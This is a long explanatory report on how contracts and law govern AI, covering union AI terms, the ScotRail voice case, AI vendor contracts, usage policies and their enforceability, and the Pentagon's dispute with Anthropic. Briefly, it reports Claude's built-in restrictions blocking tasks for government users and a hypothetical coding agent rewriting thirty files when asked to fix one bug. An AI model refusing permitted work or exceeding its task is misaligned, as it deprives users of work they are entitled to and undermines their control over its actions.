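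The advertisers may have found a levy easier to accept because theirs had these gaps, and because actors' fees can be a small part of the budget when a campaign spends heavily on airtime. They also got cable rates held at their 2022 level and the maximum period for using a commercial extended to 24 months. A negotiated AI term is usually one item in a larger trade, so its strength depends partly on what else the union wants that year. In 2026 the actors also wanted, and got, a path to merging their two pension plans.

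### Strikes and the 2026 vote

A union's strongest threat is to stop work. Writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, according to AI Job Watch, and both won their first substantial AI terms. Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI. That strike had lasted more than nine months when their union reported on it in spring 2025.

By then SAG-AFTRA had signed more than 195 games to interim and independent agreements. These let a company hire union performers during the strike if it accepted the union's terms, including those on AI. The agreements kept some members in work and put pressure on the companies still holding out, whose competitors could keep making games. They also weakened the argument that the terms were unaffordable, although a small independent developer may have very different costs from a large publisher.

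Strikes are expensive for the people who call them and work only if production has to stop, so the 2026 agreement's limit on replicas during strikes matters. Neither of SAG-AFTRA's deals on synthetic performers followed a strike. DLA Piper describes the commercials agreement as the first major agreement with the union since 2022 to be reached without a strike, and the film agreement was settled before the old contract expired.

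Members approved the film agreement by 91.4%, on a turnout of 19.3%, according to Screen Daily. That means about 18% of eligible members voted yes and fewer than 2% voted no. This is good evidence that few members felt strongly enough to oppose the deal, but it is little guide to whether the 81% who did not vote would have gone on strike for a levy. The studios had to guess at that when they refused one.

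Some members also doubt that their union speaks for them. PC Gamer reported that when SAG-AFTRA announced the Replica agreement, established voice actors complained that "nobody in our community approved this". The union published the full terms after the backlash, and they were quite protective. But voice actors are a small part of a union with about 160,000 members, and a bad precedent for voice work would hurt them far more than it would hurt most other members.

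Performers who work outside union contracts cannot threaten to strike and have no guaranteed minimum terms. The two New York voice actors who sued Lovo had only the assurances they thought to ask for by chat. Fran Drescher, then SAG-AFTRA's president, said of the Replica deal that for most performers the best protection against unauthorised digital copies "is a SAG-AFTRA contract". She was promoting the union, but if she is right, most performers who cannot get union work lack the best protection.

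### The ScotRail announcer

Older contracts can be worse, because the parties didn't think to bargain over AI when they signed them. In 2021 the Scottish voice actor Gayanne Potter made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that sells synthetic voices. She says the company told her it would use them for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later she found a Scottish voice called "Iona" on ReadSpeaker's website and was certain it was her own. In May 2025 she learned that the train operator ScotRail was using Iona for its announcements (BBC's *'Stop using my voice'*).

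According to LBC, Potter had signed what she called "standard terms", which gave ReadSpeaker the rights in her recordings. She argued that she could not have consented to a use of AI that did not then exist in its current form. ReadSpeaker replied that it had a "very clear contract" allowing it to use synthesised voices for businesses and organisations, according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*.

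Sky News had seen correspondence in which the company appeared to reassure Potter's agents that it would never sell the recordings to anyone else. Even if that promise was binding, it may not have been much use, because a company could keep the recordings to itself and still sell software that speaks in the voice it built from them. Someone negotiating today would ask about the synthetic voice, but in 2021 the recordings probably seemed the thing worth protecting.

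Potter had little recourse under British law. Jennifer Cass, a partner at the law firm Dentons, told the BBC that the UK had no protection for a person's image or voice. Potter also complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which said the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. ScotRail called the matter a dispute between ReadSpeaker and Potter and said it had no plans to remove Iona.

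Publicity helped Potter more than the contract or the law did. ScotRail belongs to the Scottish Government, so Potter's supporters could take the matter to politicians, and an opposition member of the Scottish Parliament asked the first minister about it. Transport Scotland, the government's transport agency, later said ScotRail would introduce another voice "as soon as practicable" and noted that people had raised the issue directly with ministers (BBC's *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*).

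The replacement, introduced in December 2025, is also an AI voice. Vannessa Sloan, who works in ScotRail's customer information team, recorded words, sentences and station names over 18 studio sessions, according to *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025). ScotRail made the system with ReadSpeaker, as Rail Technology Magazine reports, and planned to extend it to the rest of its trains in 2026. Sloan presumably knew what her recordings were for, which is an improvement.

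ScotRail took Potter's voice off its trains but did not accept her offer to read the announcements herself. ReadSpeaker could still license Iona to other customers. Potter said there was little more she could do, because her original job pre-dated modern voice cloning and the company was in Sweden, according to a report preserved by the AI Incident Database. Most people in her position could not have achieved even this much, because a private company, unlike ScotRail, has no minister to answer to and could have waited for the story to fade.

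### Business customers of AI vendors

Businesses that buy AI products have lawyers and budgets, yet their contracts also tend to favour the seller. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with ordinary software contracts, using data from TermScout:

| Term | AI vendors | Software market |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor claims more rights over customer data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |
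| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor guarantees that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only 33% of the AI vendors promised to cover a customer's losses if a third party sued over intellectual property. The other vendors' omission is important because several AI companies are defending copyright lawsuits.

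Mack does not state how many AI contracts she sampled, but her percentages for them could all come from as few as 24. With 24 contracts, the difference in how often vendors cap their own liability would amount to fewer than two contracts and could easily be chance. The differences on data and documentation are large enough to take more seriously. It is also unclear how many of the contracts were vendors' standard forms, which a large customer may be able to change.

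The figures cast some doubt on Mack's view that contracts filled the gap left by regulation, because nearly all AI vendors take broad data rights instead of the separate permissions she recommends. Contracts did assign the risk, mostly to the customer. This may change as vendors compete for cautious buyers, and Mack does not expect the current terms to last.

### How common AI terms are

Nobody has a complete count of AI terms in American union contracts. The largest collection is *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025), an inventory from the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Kresge reviewed more than 500 contracts and took provisions on workplace technology from over 175 of them. Kresge designed the inventory to show the range of what unions have negotiated, not to represent all contracts, and it includes long-standing clauses on technology in general. These figures therefore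 can't be used to estimate the share of union contracts with AI terms.

The collection is more useful for seeing how the clauses are changing. Kresge told Technically, a newsletter, that agreements are becoming more specific, with rules for particular tools such as generative AI and software that makes decisions about workers. Many agreements focus on process. Workers want notice before an employer introduces a system, information about how it works and a formal role in discussing its use.

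Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 1,634 union members from January and February 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, such as software that tracks workers or assigns their tasks. Notice was the most common protection, and a right to see the data was the least common.

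The survey measures what members believe their contracts contain, which may be wrong. More than 40% were unsure, so only about a fifth said that their contract had none of the listed terms. The true share of members with such a provision could be well above 38%. It could also be lower, if some members reported terms that their contracts did not contain. The questions did not cover digital replicas or the use of people's work to train AI.

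The share of respondents reporting a provision varies widely between unions. According to Equitable Growth's appendix, it is 54.5% in the Service Employees International Union and 17.4% in AFSCME, which mainly represents public employees. Each figure is based on more than 100 respondents, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The United Auto Workers figure, 46.3%, is much less certain because it is based on only 43 respondents.

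Younger union members, Black and Hispanic members and those with less formal education were more likely to report a provision, so a union can win terms for people who would have little chance of getting them alone. But members did not report provisions most often in the sectors where workers in general reported the most monitoring. Union members in retail, for example, were among the least likely to have one.

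## Acceptable use policies and whether they bind users

A large business may be able to negotiate changes to a vendor's standard contract, but most people who use AI accept the provider's terms without negotiating when they open an account. The acceptable use policy is the part of those terms that most resembles a statute, with rules on subjects ranging from chemical weapons to cheating at school. It is uncertain whether American courts would hold users to it. A provider can also enforce the policy without going to court, by refusing to serve the user, but this works much better for some models than for others.

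### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026, and Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. Both ban weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, election interference, child sexual abuse material and the promotion of self-harm. Both also restrict the use of AI in decisions that can seriously affect someone's life. OpenAI does not let customers automate such decisions in areas like housing, credit and employment without human review. Anthropic requires customers to have a qualified person review the model's recommendation and to tell the affected person that AI was involved.

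Both companies restrict impersonation, but they define it differently. Henderson and Lemley quote older rules from Google and Meta, which may have changed since.

| Policy | What it forbids | What it leaves room for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Impersonation, and use of a person's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Uses with consent, and perhaps obvious caricature |
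| Anthropic, 2026 | Impersonating real people to mislead an audience about where content came from | Clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction |
| Google, 2023 | Impersonating a living or dead person in order to deceive | Impersonation with explicit disclosure |
| Meta's Llama 2, 2023 | Impersonating someone without consent, authorisation or legal right | Uses with consent |

Most of these rules protect the audience from deception more than they protect the person whose face or voice someone has copied. A studio that put a scanned extra into a drama's crowd scene could argue that viewers know they are watching fiction.

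The extra would be better protected by the terms for specific OpenAI products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prohibit customers from using its image and video features to reproduce anyone's likeness without "express consent and all necessary rights", whether or not the result could fool anybody. The same condition applies to a tool that creates synthetic voices. OpenAI's *Ad tools terms* also ban any "unauthorized digital replica" in advertisements. These clauses come close to the consent rule that the actors' union won by striking, but they don't require a description of the intended use or a minimum payment. A broad release signed on the morning of the shoot might well count as express consent.

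OpenAI also required consent in Sora, the video generator it closed in 2026. Users who uploaded pictures of people had to attest that those people had agreed, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. People who registered their own likeness could choose who used it and withdraw permission later. The second control is stronger because the software can enforce it, while an attestation depends on the uploader's honesty.

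Providers can revise their policies quickly. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 updates since February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools to generate tweets and Instagram posts. It announced its latest changes on October 21, 2026, and they took effect 30 days later. Anthropic gave about the same notice for an earlier revision, described in its *Usage policy update* (2025). The actors' union may have to wait until 2030 to close a gap in its film agreement, but actors, unlike users, get to vote on their terms.

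### How the terms reach users

Anyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly is dealing with the provider. Many others reach the same models through another company's product, and the provider needs that company's help to bind them to its acceptable use policy.

Suppose a furniture shop buys access to Claude through a cloud company and uses it to build a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone in this chain, including the shopper. But the shopper may never have heard of Anthropic, and a court would probably ask whether the shop gave her reasonable notice of the rules. If it did not, Anthropic can still hold the shop responsible under their agreement or cut off its access.

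Flow-down clauses make this responsibility explicit. A business that uses OpenAI's synthetic voice tool must require its users to obtain consent for any voice they copy and to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Customers must also ensure that their users follow OpenAI's technical documentation.

Each additional company in the chain makes the rules harder to apply. Cloud companies have their own policies and also sell models from several developers whose policies differ. In 2024 Amazon's cloud service offered models from Anthropic and six other developers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found that Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the categories compared. To enforce all these policies, a cloud company would need different filters for different models, and Klyman found little evidence that any cloud company had built them.

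Providers also want to know who is reselling access. OpenAI now requires companies to get its approval before running a service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly. Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale and proxy services, which pass one person's requests through another person's account.

### What studies of the terms have found

Klyman compared the acceptable use policies of 30 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other people can adapt) as they stood in April 2024. Klyman listed every distinct use that at least one policy prohibited, 127 in all, and then recorded which policies named each use in nearly identical words. Anthropic prohibited 69 of the 127 uses, OpenAI 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only six.

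A longer list of prohibited uses does not necessarily make a policy stricter, since all 30 policies also prohibited anything illegal. Klyman found that 26 policies named misinformation or disinformation, while only 21 named harm to children or child sexual abuse material, and takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. A simpler explanation is that the general ban already covers child sexual abuse material because it is illegal, but a good deal of misinformation is lawful, so a developer that wants to forbid it has to name it.

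Some restrictions were oddly specific, such as AI21 Labs' ban on automatically posting its model's output to any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Others were very broad. Meta prohibited uses of Llama 2 that risked death or bodily harm, and listed operating "heavy machinery" among its examples without defining the term. A company using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot might have broken the rule without endangering anyone.

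Of the 30 policies, 22 also protected the developers' businesses by restricting competition, while only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. Six of the 22 banned users from training other models on the output, and the other 16 banned them from building a competing service.

For *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (2025), Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues read the terms of 13 services from several countries that generated text, images, audio or video. They did this between January and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Eleven services gave users ownership of the output, one seemed to keep it and one was unclear. Ten made the user responsible if the output infringed copyright, and the researchers recorded the question as not applicable for the other three.

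Midjourney, an image generator, had a clause warning users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money, "we're going to come find you". Henderson and Lemley report that Midjourney removed the clause after researchers complained that it discouraged them from testing whether the model copied protected work.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that the companies presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, much as social media platforms do. This comparison understates the companies' role, because a social network hosts pictures that other people made, while an image generator makes the picture using a model that the company trained. The study is small and the researchers call their results qualitative, so it is better evidence of an early pattern than of what providers do now.

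*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analyses 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers separately coded the clauses on ownership, liability, data and use, and discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed. The documents generally gave users rights in the code and made them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. Replit and Cursor also required users to cover the company's losses from certain claims, and Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid, whichever was greater.

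Holding users responsible for what an AI coding tool does is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it. It is harder to defend when someone asks an agent to fix one bug and it rewrites thirty files overnight. Treude argues that the terms treat whatever an agent does as something the user did. OpenAI's November 2026 terms explicitly make users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf. The user chooses the task and the agent's permissions, but the provider knows far more about how the agent is likely to fail.

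### Is there a contract, and is there a copyright?

By the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI developer that had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its use restrictions. The companies could afford lawyers, and there had been many breaches. Henderson and Lemley think it more likely that the companies didn't sue because they might lose.

To enforce an acceptable use policy as a contract, a developer would first have to prove that the user agreed to it. This is usually easy, because most American courts hold visitors to a website's terms if it displayed a conspicuous link to them. Anthropic made people accept its terms when they created an account. But people could use ChatGPT without logging in, and some websites offered copies of other companies' models without showing any terms on the page. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (January 2024), a federal court in California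 rejected Meta's claim that Bright Data had breached Meta's terms by collecting public data from Facebook and Instagram, because anyone could see the data without an account.

Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a user publishes ChatGPT's answers and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger is not bound by OpenAI's terms. Copyright in the answers would solve this problem because it applies to everyone. Software companies rely on copyright when they license their code, since a person who copies the code without following the licence can be liable for infringement.

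Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI developers have a copyright to license. They go through four things that a developer might claim to own:

- The model's output probably has no copyright owner unless a person contributed enough creative work to it, and that person would normally be the user. The U.S. Copyright Office has refused to register purely machine-made material. Most developers disclaim ownership of the output anyway.
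- The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Engineers choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the numbers. The weights also work like a procedure, and copyright does not cover procedures.
- The training data mostly belongs to other people. A developer could claim copyright in its selection, but taking nearly everything available on the internet involves little creativity.
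- The software that runs the model is probably protected, but other programmers can write a substitute.

The argument that copyright doesn't protect model weights is the most open to challenge. Someone who downloads a model copies the whole file, and courts have treated copying a program's ones and zeros as infringement even though no human can read them. Henderson and Lemley reply that those ones and zeros are a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. This distinction is sensible, but engineers make many choices that shape a model, and a judge might find enough human authorship in those choices for copyright to apply.

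AI companies also have a reason not to claim copyright in their models on the basis of the material stored inside them. Authors and artists suing these companies argue that the models contain copies of their works, and such a claim would support that argument.

### When federal law overrides the contract

Without a copyright, a developer would have to rely on state contract law. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, a rule called preemption. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left facts and ideas free for anyone to copy, and a state-law right to stop that copying would defeat the purpose.

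Courts disagree about whether an ordinary contract creates a right equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that it usually does not, because a contract affects only the people who agreed to it. The appeals court in New York took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim as an attempt to control copying.

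A developer that sued someone for training a rival model on its output would be in a similar position to Genius, because it would be using a contract to restrict copying of text it does not own.

William Alsup, a federal judge in California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May 2024). Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. Alsup ruled that X's claims conflicted with copyright law for three reasons. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet it wanted to exclude everyone else from using them. Its terms would have prevented copying that the law permits as fair use, and restricted the use of facts that nobody owns. Alsup objected to a "massive regime of adhesive terms" imposed on the public, which he distinguished from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties.

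These cases are the best guide to how a court might approach an AI developer's use policy, though none of them involved one. They suggest that the outcome could depend heavily on where the developer sues.

Clauses against competition face additional problems. A developer that relied on copyright would face the doctrine of copyright misuse, which stops owners from using a copyright to control things it does not cover. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court applied this doctrine to a software licence that barred the customer from competing for 99 years. If the developer relied on contract instead, antitrust law could be an obstacle. Companies are mostly free to choose their customers, but courts are more suspicious of a company that deals only with customers who promise not to compete.

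OpenAI seems to have anticipated some of this criticism in its latest policy. In 2023 its terms simply prohibited using its output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". The 2026 version prohibits using the output to train models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. It gives a safety reason, which is that training on the output can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards.

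The safety concern is legitimate, but the ban covers only models that compete with OpenAI, and other models could be just as dangerous. A court following Henderson and Lemley's reasoning would probably still see the ban as mainly a restriction on competition, although the stated safety purpose gives OpenAI a better argument than it had before.

Developers get little help from other laws. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer does not violate the federal anti-hacking statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. An authorized chatbot user who asks for something the policy prohibits has probably broken only the contract.

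### The terms most likely to survive

Henderson and Lemley think some restrictions could survive. Preemption is aimed at rights that resemble copyright, and a ban on fraud or impersonation has a different purpose. They expect the most specific terms, and those least concerned with copying, to have the best chance.

Cases about the right of publicity give some support to clauses that ban unauthorised replicas. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a clothing company printed a photograph of surfers in a surfing-themed catalogue, named them, and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. Copyright law did not preempt the surfers' claim because it concerned the commercial use of their identities, not just the copying of a photograph. A developer could similarly argue that its ban on unauthorised replicas does not regulate who may copy a video file. If that is right, the clauses that matter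 most to performers are more likely to survive preemption than those that protect AI companies from competitors.

In courts that follow the Chicago decision, preemption may not be much of an obstacle if the user clearly agreed to the terms. Business customers that negotiate their contracts would also have difficulty relying on Alsup's reasoning, because he expressly excluded such contracts from it.

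Terms can also influence people without a lawsuit. A company's lawyers will usually advise it to follow a policy that might be enforceable, because breaching it risks an expensive case with an uncertain result. Klyman therefore expects acceptable use policies to affect cautious corporate users, but not to change the average individual's behaviour much. Someone running a romance scam already risks prison, so a possible claim for breach of contract is unlikely to deter them.

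Suing a user who broke the acceptable use policy by cheating people might not be worthwhile for the developer. It would have to prove its own loss, which could be little more than bad publicity, and then collect the money. The people the user cheated would have suffered most of the harm, but they were not parties to the contract.

AI companies have a further reason not to sue over breaches of their terms. Many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms prohibited it. If a developer persuades a judge that website terms are binding, it strengthens the case against its own past conduct. If it loses, it may set a precedent against its other terms. Similar reasoning may explain why, as of late 2024, Google had not sued the AI companies that were reportedly collecting YouTube videos in breach of its terms.

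### Models that anyone can download

Use restrictions are weakest for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's study released their main models this way. Nearly all the problems described so far are more severe for open-weight models.

Developers often release models under licences that broadly permit use and sharing but list forbidden uses. Some write their own, as Meta did for Llama. Others use one of the standard Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), the best known of which are the OpenRAIL licences. The licence for an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, prohibits using the model to give medical advice. The practice spread quickly, partly because developers could reuse one another's texts. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence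 when Klyman wrote.

Licences for model weights use a legal method that comes from open-source software. Copying code without the programmer's permission infringes her copyright, so she can attach conditions to that permission. The conditions can apply to everyone who later receives the code, even if they never sign a contract. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need the developer's copyright permission to copy them. The developer then has to prove a contract with each user, and someone who downloads a modified copy from a third party may never have agreed to one.

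Even if copyright protects model weights, the licences may be hard to enforce against later users. Klyman reports one critic's argument that a RAIL licence does not oblige the first user to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and that the original developer cannot sue the next user either. On this view, there could be nobody able to enforce a restriction against the person who broke it, even if it appears in every copy of the licence.

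A developer can quickly lose control of its model, as Meta did in 2023. After unofficial copies of its first Llama model appeared online, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted them. Some recipients contested the notices while the copies kept spreading, and Meta eventually gave up. It had more money and lawyers than almost any other developer, and it was only trying to stop people from sharing the model. Finding out what they did with it on their own machines would have been much harder.

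In the clearest misuse of those years, people modified image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The developers' licences generally had terms against this, but Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued over it. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition statute to sue the operators of websites offering such images, so he did not need to show that they had accepted a licence or that the model was copyrighted.

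Open developers in Klyman's sample prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for closed developers. Klyman suggests several reasons, including the standard RAIL text and the absence of any open developers without a policy from the sample. Another is that a long list has few drawbacks for a developer that can't enforce it.

A hospital or bank that downloads a model will probably respect the licence's restrictions, and a researcher who wants to behave responsibly may find them useful as guidance.

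### Refusing requests and closing accounts

A provider that runs the model on its own computers is in a much stronger position. Without holding a copyright or going to court, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, scan what users type, and close the accounts of people who break the rules.

Under its policy, Anthropic can warn users, slow or limit their service, or suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI warns that users may lose access or face other penalties, and lets them appeal. Both companies have programmes or approval procedures for some sensitive uses that they would otherwise block, and separate arrangements for government customers.

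In an early case from January 2024, supporters of Dean Phillips, who was running for US president, used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot that spoke to voters as Phillips. OpenAI banned the developer's account, citing its usage policies, whereas a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the campaign.

A provider can also close the accounts of people whom a court cannot reach. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted covert influence operations that used its models, and in August it announced that it had done the same to an Iranian misinformation campaign, as Henderson and Lemley note. An American judgment for breach of contract would probably have had little effect on operators in Iran.

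Closing an account does not withdraw what its owner has already published, and a banned user may come back. Anthropic sensibly prohibits people from getting around a ban through another account, but that rule is aimed at people who have already broken the rules. Resold access makes the problem worse because the provider may know only the reseller, not the person making the request. If it closes the reseller's account, it may cut off honest customers as well as the one it wanted to stop. This helps explain why OpenAI wants to approve resale services in advance. A user banned from every hosted service can still download an open-weight model, perhaps a less capable one, and run it without an account.

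Technical controls do not cover everything in the policies either. Henderson and Lemley report that models would give medical, financial and legal advice despite terms that restricted it. That finding dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently, but some rules will always be hard to apply automatically. For example, the text of an email asking someone to reset a password may not show whether it comes from the bank's security team or from a thief.

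Closer monitoring would catch more misuse but reduce everyone else's privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a provider that looks for violations may have to examine those conversations too. The provider will also make mistakes, because a novelist writing about a poisoning and a person planning one may ask some of the same questions.

Outsiders have had little information to judge how well providers enforce their policies. Klyman cites a 2024 study that obtained transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten disclosed some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether users received a reason. Google reported taking no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, which could have meant that it found few violations, dealt with them under other policies, or made little effort to find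 them.

A provider may also decide that a breach is not worth pursuing, particularly if the customer pays well. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies, but Klyman notes that it does not require developers to enforce them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require providers to act against illegal use, by warning users, limiting what they can do or suspending the service. However, the rules also make providers responsible for enforcing the Chinese government's restrictions on political speech.

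## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

A provider that runs its own model can often spot misuse and close the account responsible. Anthropic could do neither when its customer was the U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's terms barred the military from two uses of its model, Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both bans. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the declaration was legal.

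### A limit that existed only on paper

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work.

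Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a federal appeals court opinion from the D.C. Circuit, illustrates such warfare with the example of a system that picks out a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the weapon by itself.

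On the public version of Claude, Anthropic backs up its usage policy with software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The equivalent software on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The California court therefore described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". If an official had asked Claude to compile files on millions of Americans, its training might have led it to refuse some of the requests, but Anthropic could not have stopped the work and might never have found out about it.

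Enforcing the policy by contract was also indirect. The companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to the policy, so if someone breached it on one of those platforms, Anthropic's clearest claim would probably have been against the company running the platform, which was its business partner. Whether the Pentagon was also bound would depend on the terms of that partner's contract with the department.

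Even so, the Pentagon took the two bans seriously enough to spend months trying to remove them.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his objections to using Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance partly because AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". More reliable models might therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but his objection to surveillance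 would probably last until Congress changed the law.

Suppose an agency buys the location records of 50 million phones from a data broker, and its lawyers conclude that it needs no warrant. Analysts could examine only a small fraction of those records on their own, but with AI the agency could work out where each phone's owner sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. An "any lawful use" clause would allow this if the lawyers are right, while a ban on mass surveillance would forbid it either way.

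On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position a general rule, issuing a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. The dispute then concerned more than one supplier, because an exception for Anthropic would have given every other AI company a reason to ask for its own.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, bans on these uses would have restricted it little in practice. Much of the disagreement was about who decides what counts as surveillance or human involvement, and whether a supplier may hold the military to a definition.

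Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an undisputed account in the California ruling. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

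### The government's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander who plans an operation around software needs to know it will work. Terms like "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" have no settled meaning, so a vendor and its military customer may discover during an operation that they understand them differently. A person can accept this argument and still think well of Anthropic.

An Anthropic executive had already questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon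 that the company had no objection to that use. But a military planner could reasonably want to know that before the operation.

Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but for an officer facing an incoming missile, a rule that depends on someone answering the phone is hardly better than a flat prohibition. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. That is a fair reply to Michael's claim that the company wanted an "approval role", but it does not address the impracticality of calling during an attack.

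Another concern was that Anthropic could change what Claude refuses to do each time it trained a new version. Anthropic cannot change a model that the military has installed, but the military needs replacements because AI improves quickly. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The Pentagon tests models before installing them, but no set of tests can cover every order that a soldier might give.

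Ending Anthropic's own contract might not have solved the problem either, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military. The Pentagon could have examined each use separately, but this would have been slow, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break".

Others also made Michael's argument about democratic control. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of essential AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

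These are good reasons to buy AI from another company, but weaker reasons for what the government did. The Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

### From refusal to blacklist

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a caterer at a naval base from buying Claude for its own office. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised such a ban.

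The formal designations, which Hegseth signed on March 3, were narrower. They excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work as a contractor or subcontractor. But on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The government continued to deal with Anthropic afterwards. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. She said the same of Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

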